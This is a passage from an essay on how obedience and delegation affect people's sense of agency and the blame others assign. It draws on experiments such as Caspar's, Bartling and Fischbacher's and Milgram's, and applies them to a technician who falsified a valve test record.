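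Caspar's volunteers worked in pairs and took turns harming each other for small sums, either by taking the other's money or by giving her a painful shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them which key to press. They judged the delay between the key press and a tone to be longer when they were following orders, which suggests that their actions felt less like their own.

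Other studies have found the same effect. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, a more recent study, the same person was always the victim, so participants never had to fear being next. They still gave longer time estimates under orders. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar and her colleagues found the effect in two further experiments, whether or not the key press led to a shock.

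The people who gave the orders, like their subordinates, showed less sense of agency than people who both chose and acted. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* compared people who made the decision with people who only passed it on. Their sense of agency didn't differ, and in both roles their empathy for the victim differed from that of people who delivered the shock themselves. So a hierarchy may leave nobody feeling that its actions are their own. But that feeling is a poor guide to responsibility, because otherwise an organisation could eliminate responsibility by adding a layer of management.

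Researchers still disagree about what temporal binding measures. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, a paper from December 2025, notes that it may reflect the experience of agency only indirectly. But people who follow orders also report feeling less responsible, according to *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, and *When the brain says “No!”* adds that they feel less guilt. It is therefore reasonable to accept that orders change how people feel.

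Those feelings are poor evidence of how responsible people are. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 study, found that military cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone. It would be odd to give the cadets less credit for refusing, and they may deserve more if disobeying was harder for them. Similarly, a technician who felt that the false number was the engineer's doing still knew what it meant and could have written the true one.

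### Whom people punish

Bystanders' opinions can determine which employees get fired. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether a person can avoid blame by passing a decision to somebody else. They put students into groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could give everyone five points, or give himself and player B nine each and the other two players one each. He could also let B decide. Afterwards, one of the two remaining players could give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

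When A chose the unfair split himself, these players took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he passed the decision to B and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The share of As who delegated rose from 17 percent in a version without punishment to 56 percent when punishment was possible. Companies also seem to understand that delegating can shift blame. Bartling and Fischbacher mention a consulting firm that offers temporary executives, who can make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders aren't blamed for them when they start.

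Sparing A is somewhat reasonable. About 40 percent of the Bs chose the unfair split, so an A who delegated risked other people's money but didn't ensure that they lost it. When A left the decision to a computerised die with the same odds, the other players took 2.98 points from him after an unfair result. A had taken the same risk in both cases, so they apparently punished him less when there was another person to blame.

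*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that people shift blame even to an intermediary who can choose only between two unfair outcomes. They punished the delegator less than if he had chosen directly, and they punished the intermediary more. This result is harder to defend, because anyone who delegated guaranteed an unfair outcome. If customers judged the valve maker this way, a director could protect himself by letting a junior manager decide which of two faulty batches to ship.

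Having someone else deliver bad news doesn't always deflect blame. In *Shifting Blame?* (2018), people punished more when a spokesperson delivered it. Spokespersons tended to express regret rather than explain why the decision was necessary, and recipients seemed to take this as an attempt to avoid blame.

### Whether the blame adds up to 100 percent

The punishments in Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment seem to divide a roughly fixed total between the players. On average, A and B together lost 5.02 points when A chose unfairly and 5.27 when B did. But nobody could take away more than seven points in total, so a player who thought that A and B both deserved the maximum had no way to show it. Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, points out that Bartling and Fischbacher's proposed formula for responsibility also divides a fixed total, since everyone's shares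 always add up to one.

When people rate each person's responsibility separately, the ratings often add up to more than 100 percent. In Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun's 2011 paper, *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four*, the ratings totaled roughly 100 percent when two people were involved, but more in larger groups.

Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues, in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, asked 144 people about an oil spill like the one in the Gulf of Mexico. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average blame ratings were 78.81 for the company that made the decisions, 60.80 for the company that installed the rig and 46.49 for the company that owned it, which add up to about 186. The same participants also divided exactly 100 percent of the blame among the three companies when the researchers told them to. So people don't seem firmly committed to the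 pie fallacy, the idea that blame is a fixed total to be divided, though they will go along with it if a question assumes it.

However, these totals don't show that people reject dilution. If people gave a lone culprit a blame rating of 90 and three culprits 60 each, the total would double to 180, but each of the three would get less blame than the lone culprit. To find out whether people believe in dilution, researchers need to keep one person's conduct the same and change only how many others were involved.

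Engl argues that a person's responsibility for a harm depends on how others were involved. In an old puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, who doesn't know this, empties the bottle. The traveller dies of thirst. Engl thinks each enemy is only partly responsible, because the traveller would have died even if that enemy had done nothing. He expects many people to agree. But when a harm needs everyone's contribution, he thinks each person is fully responsible. He tested his general theory on four pairs of short scenarios, and people's ratings differed in the direction he predicted for all four.

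This is nearly the opposite of Kaiserman's view of the two assassins. If ordinary people agree with Engl, then rather than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone involved, they may care about how close each person came to making a difference, as Chockler and Halpern do, though that doesn't settle who deserves blame.

### Replaceable tailors and human billiard balls

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied whether being replaceable makes people seem less responsible. They described a village that needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. In one example, three other carpenters could have stepped in, but only one other tailor. Across three experiments, participants held a person more responsible for the ship when that person would have been harder to replace.

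This finding may not help the technician, whose colleague would have faked the result if she hadn't. The village always got its ship, so participants were giving credit for a success, and people may think differently about blame. Wu and Gerstenberg found the same pattern when physical objects replaced the villagers. Since nobody thinks an object deserves praise, participants were probably judging how important each cause was. Wu and Gerstenberg say that their model is about causal responsibility, and that moral responsibility also depends on a person's character and state of mind.

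Sharma, Flores-Robles and Gantman (2023) suggest that people picture a company as a single person, with the boss as the mind and the employee as the body. In three experiments, participants held the boss significantly more responsible than the employee, unless the employee acted before the boss wanted the action done, against the boss's wishes, or outside them. When an employee did exactly what the boss wanted, people tended to see the action as mechanical, "like a billiard ball".

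The exceptions make sense because a boss's wishes shouldn't count for much if they had nothing to do with what the employee did. Blomberg made this point with the hired attacker who forgets his promise. But the billiard ball is no better a comparison than Pettit's molecule, because the technician could have refused.

Observers may still have noticed a difference between bosses and employees that some of the philosophers' cases leave out. Ludwig's attackers and bucket carriers are equals, whereas a boss usually has more options than an employee and often knows more about the likely results. People who blame bosses more for those reasons are right to do so, unless they commit the pie fallacy and subtract that blame from the employee's.

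### When a finding can support an excuse

An experiment can help excuse an employee if it shows that situations like hers weaken people's control over what they do or keep them from seeing the harm. Milgram's participants had some control. They sweated, argued with the experimenter and tried to talk their way out, and nearly all of them stopped when two other teachers did. But far fewer people carried on when the experimenter was out of the room, even though the learner screamed just as loudly. They seem to have responded more to the experimenter's presence than to the learner they thought they were hurting.

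If freedom means responding to reasons, as Kaiserman thinks, these results may show a partial loss of freedom. They may also just show that people care too much about avoiding a scene, which is a fault and doesn't excuse them. The results do give the rest of us a reason to be less self-righteous, since most people who feel sure they would have refused are probably overconfident, but a wrong can be serious even if it is common.

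Other people's behaviour can also mislead someone about what is going on. A new tester who sees experienced colleagues cross out numbers every day, without anybody objecting, may reasonably conclude that they are correcting clerical errors. She then has the ordinary excuse of ignorance. The technician doesn't have that excuse, because she had seen the valve fail.

Drawing conclusions about jobs from an hour in a laboratory is risky. A participant will probably never see the experimenter again, while an employee depends on her boss for her wages and her next reference, so she risks more by refusing. But she also has training, colleagues she can talk to and usually more time. The technician had four days between the false entry and the shipment, which is longer than any experiment on obedience lasts.

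In one way, the experiments make it harder to plead duress. Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their money, and 67 of the 80 still pressed every switch. People will evidently obey even when nobody is threatening them. So an employee's obedience to a harmful instruction does not by itself show that she was afraid of losing her job.

The findings weaken the excuses of people who give instructions more than anyone else's. Thompson holds that executives should expect the kinds of fault that are probable in their organisations, and sixty years of research have shown that obedience is one of the more predictable ones. An engineer who stands over a junior technician and asks her to record a false number can't claim to be surprised when she does. The manager can't say he was relying on her to refuse unless he had made refusing easy, for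 example by having two people run each test and letting either of them stop the batch.
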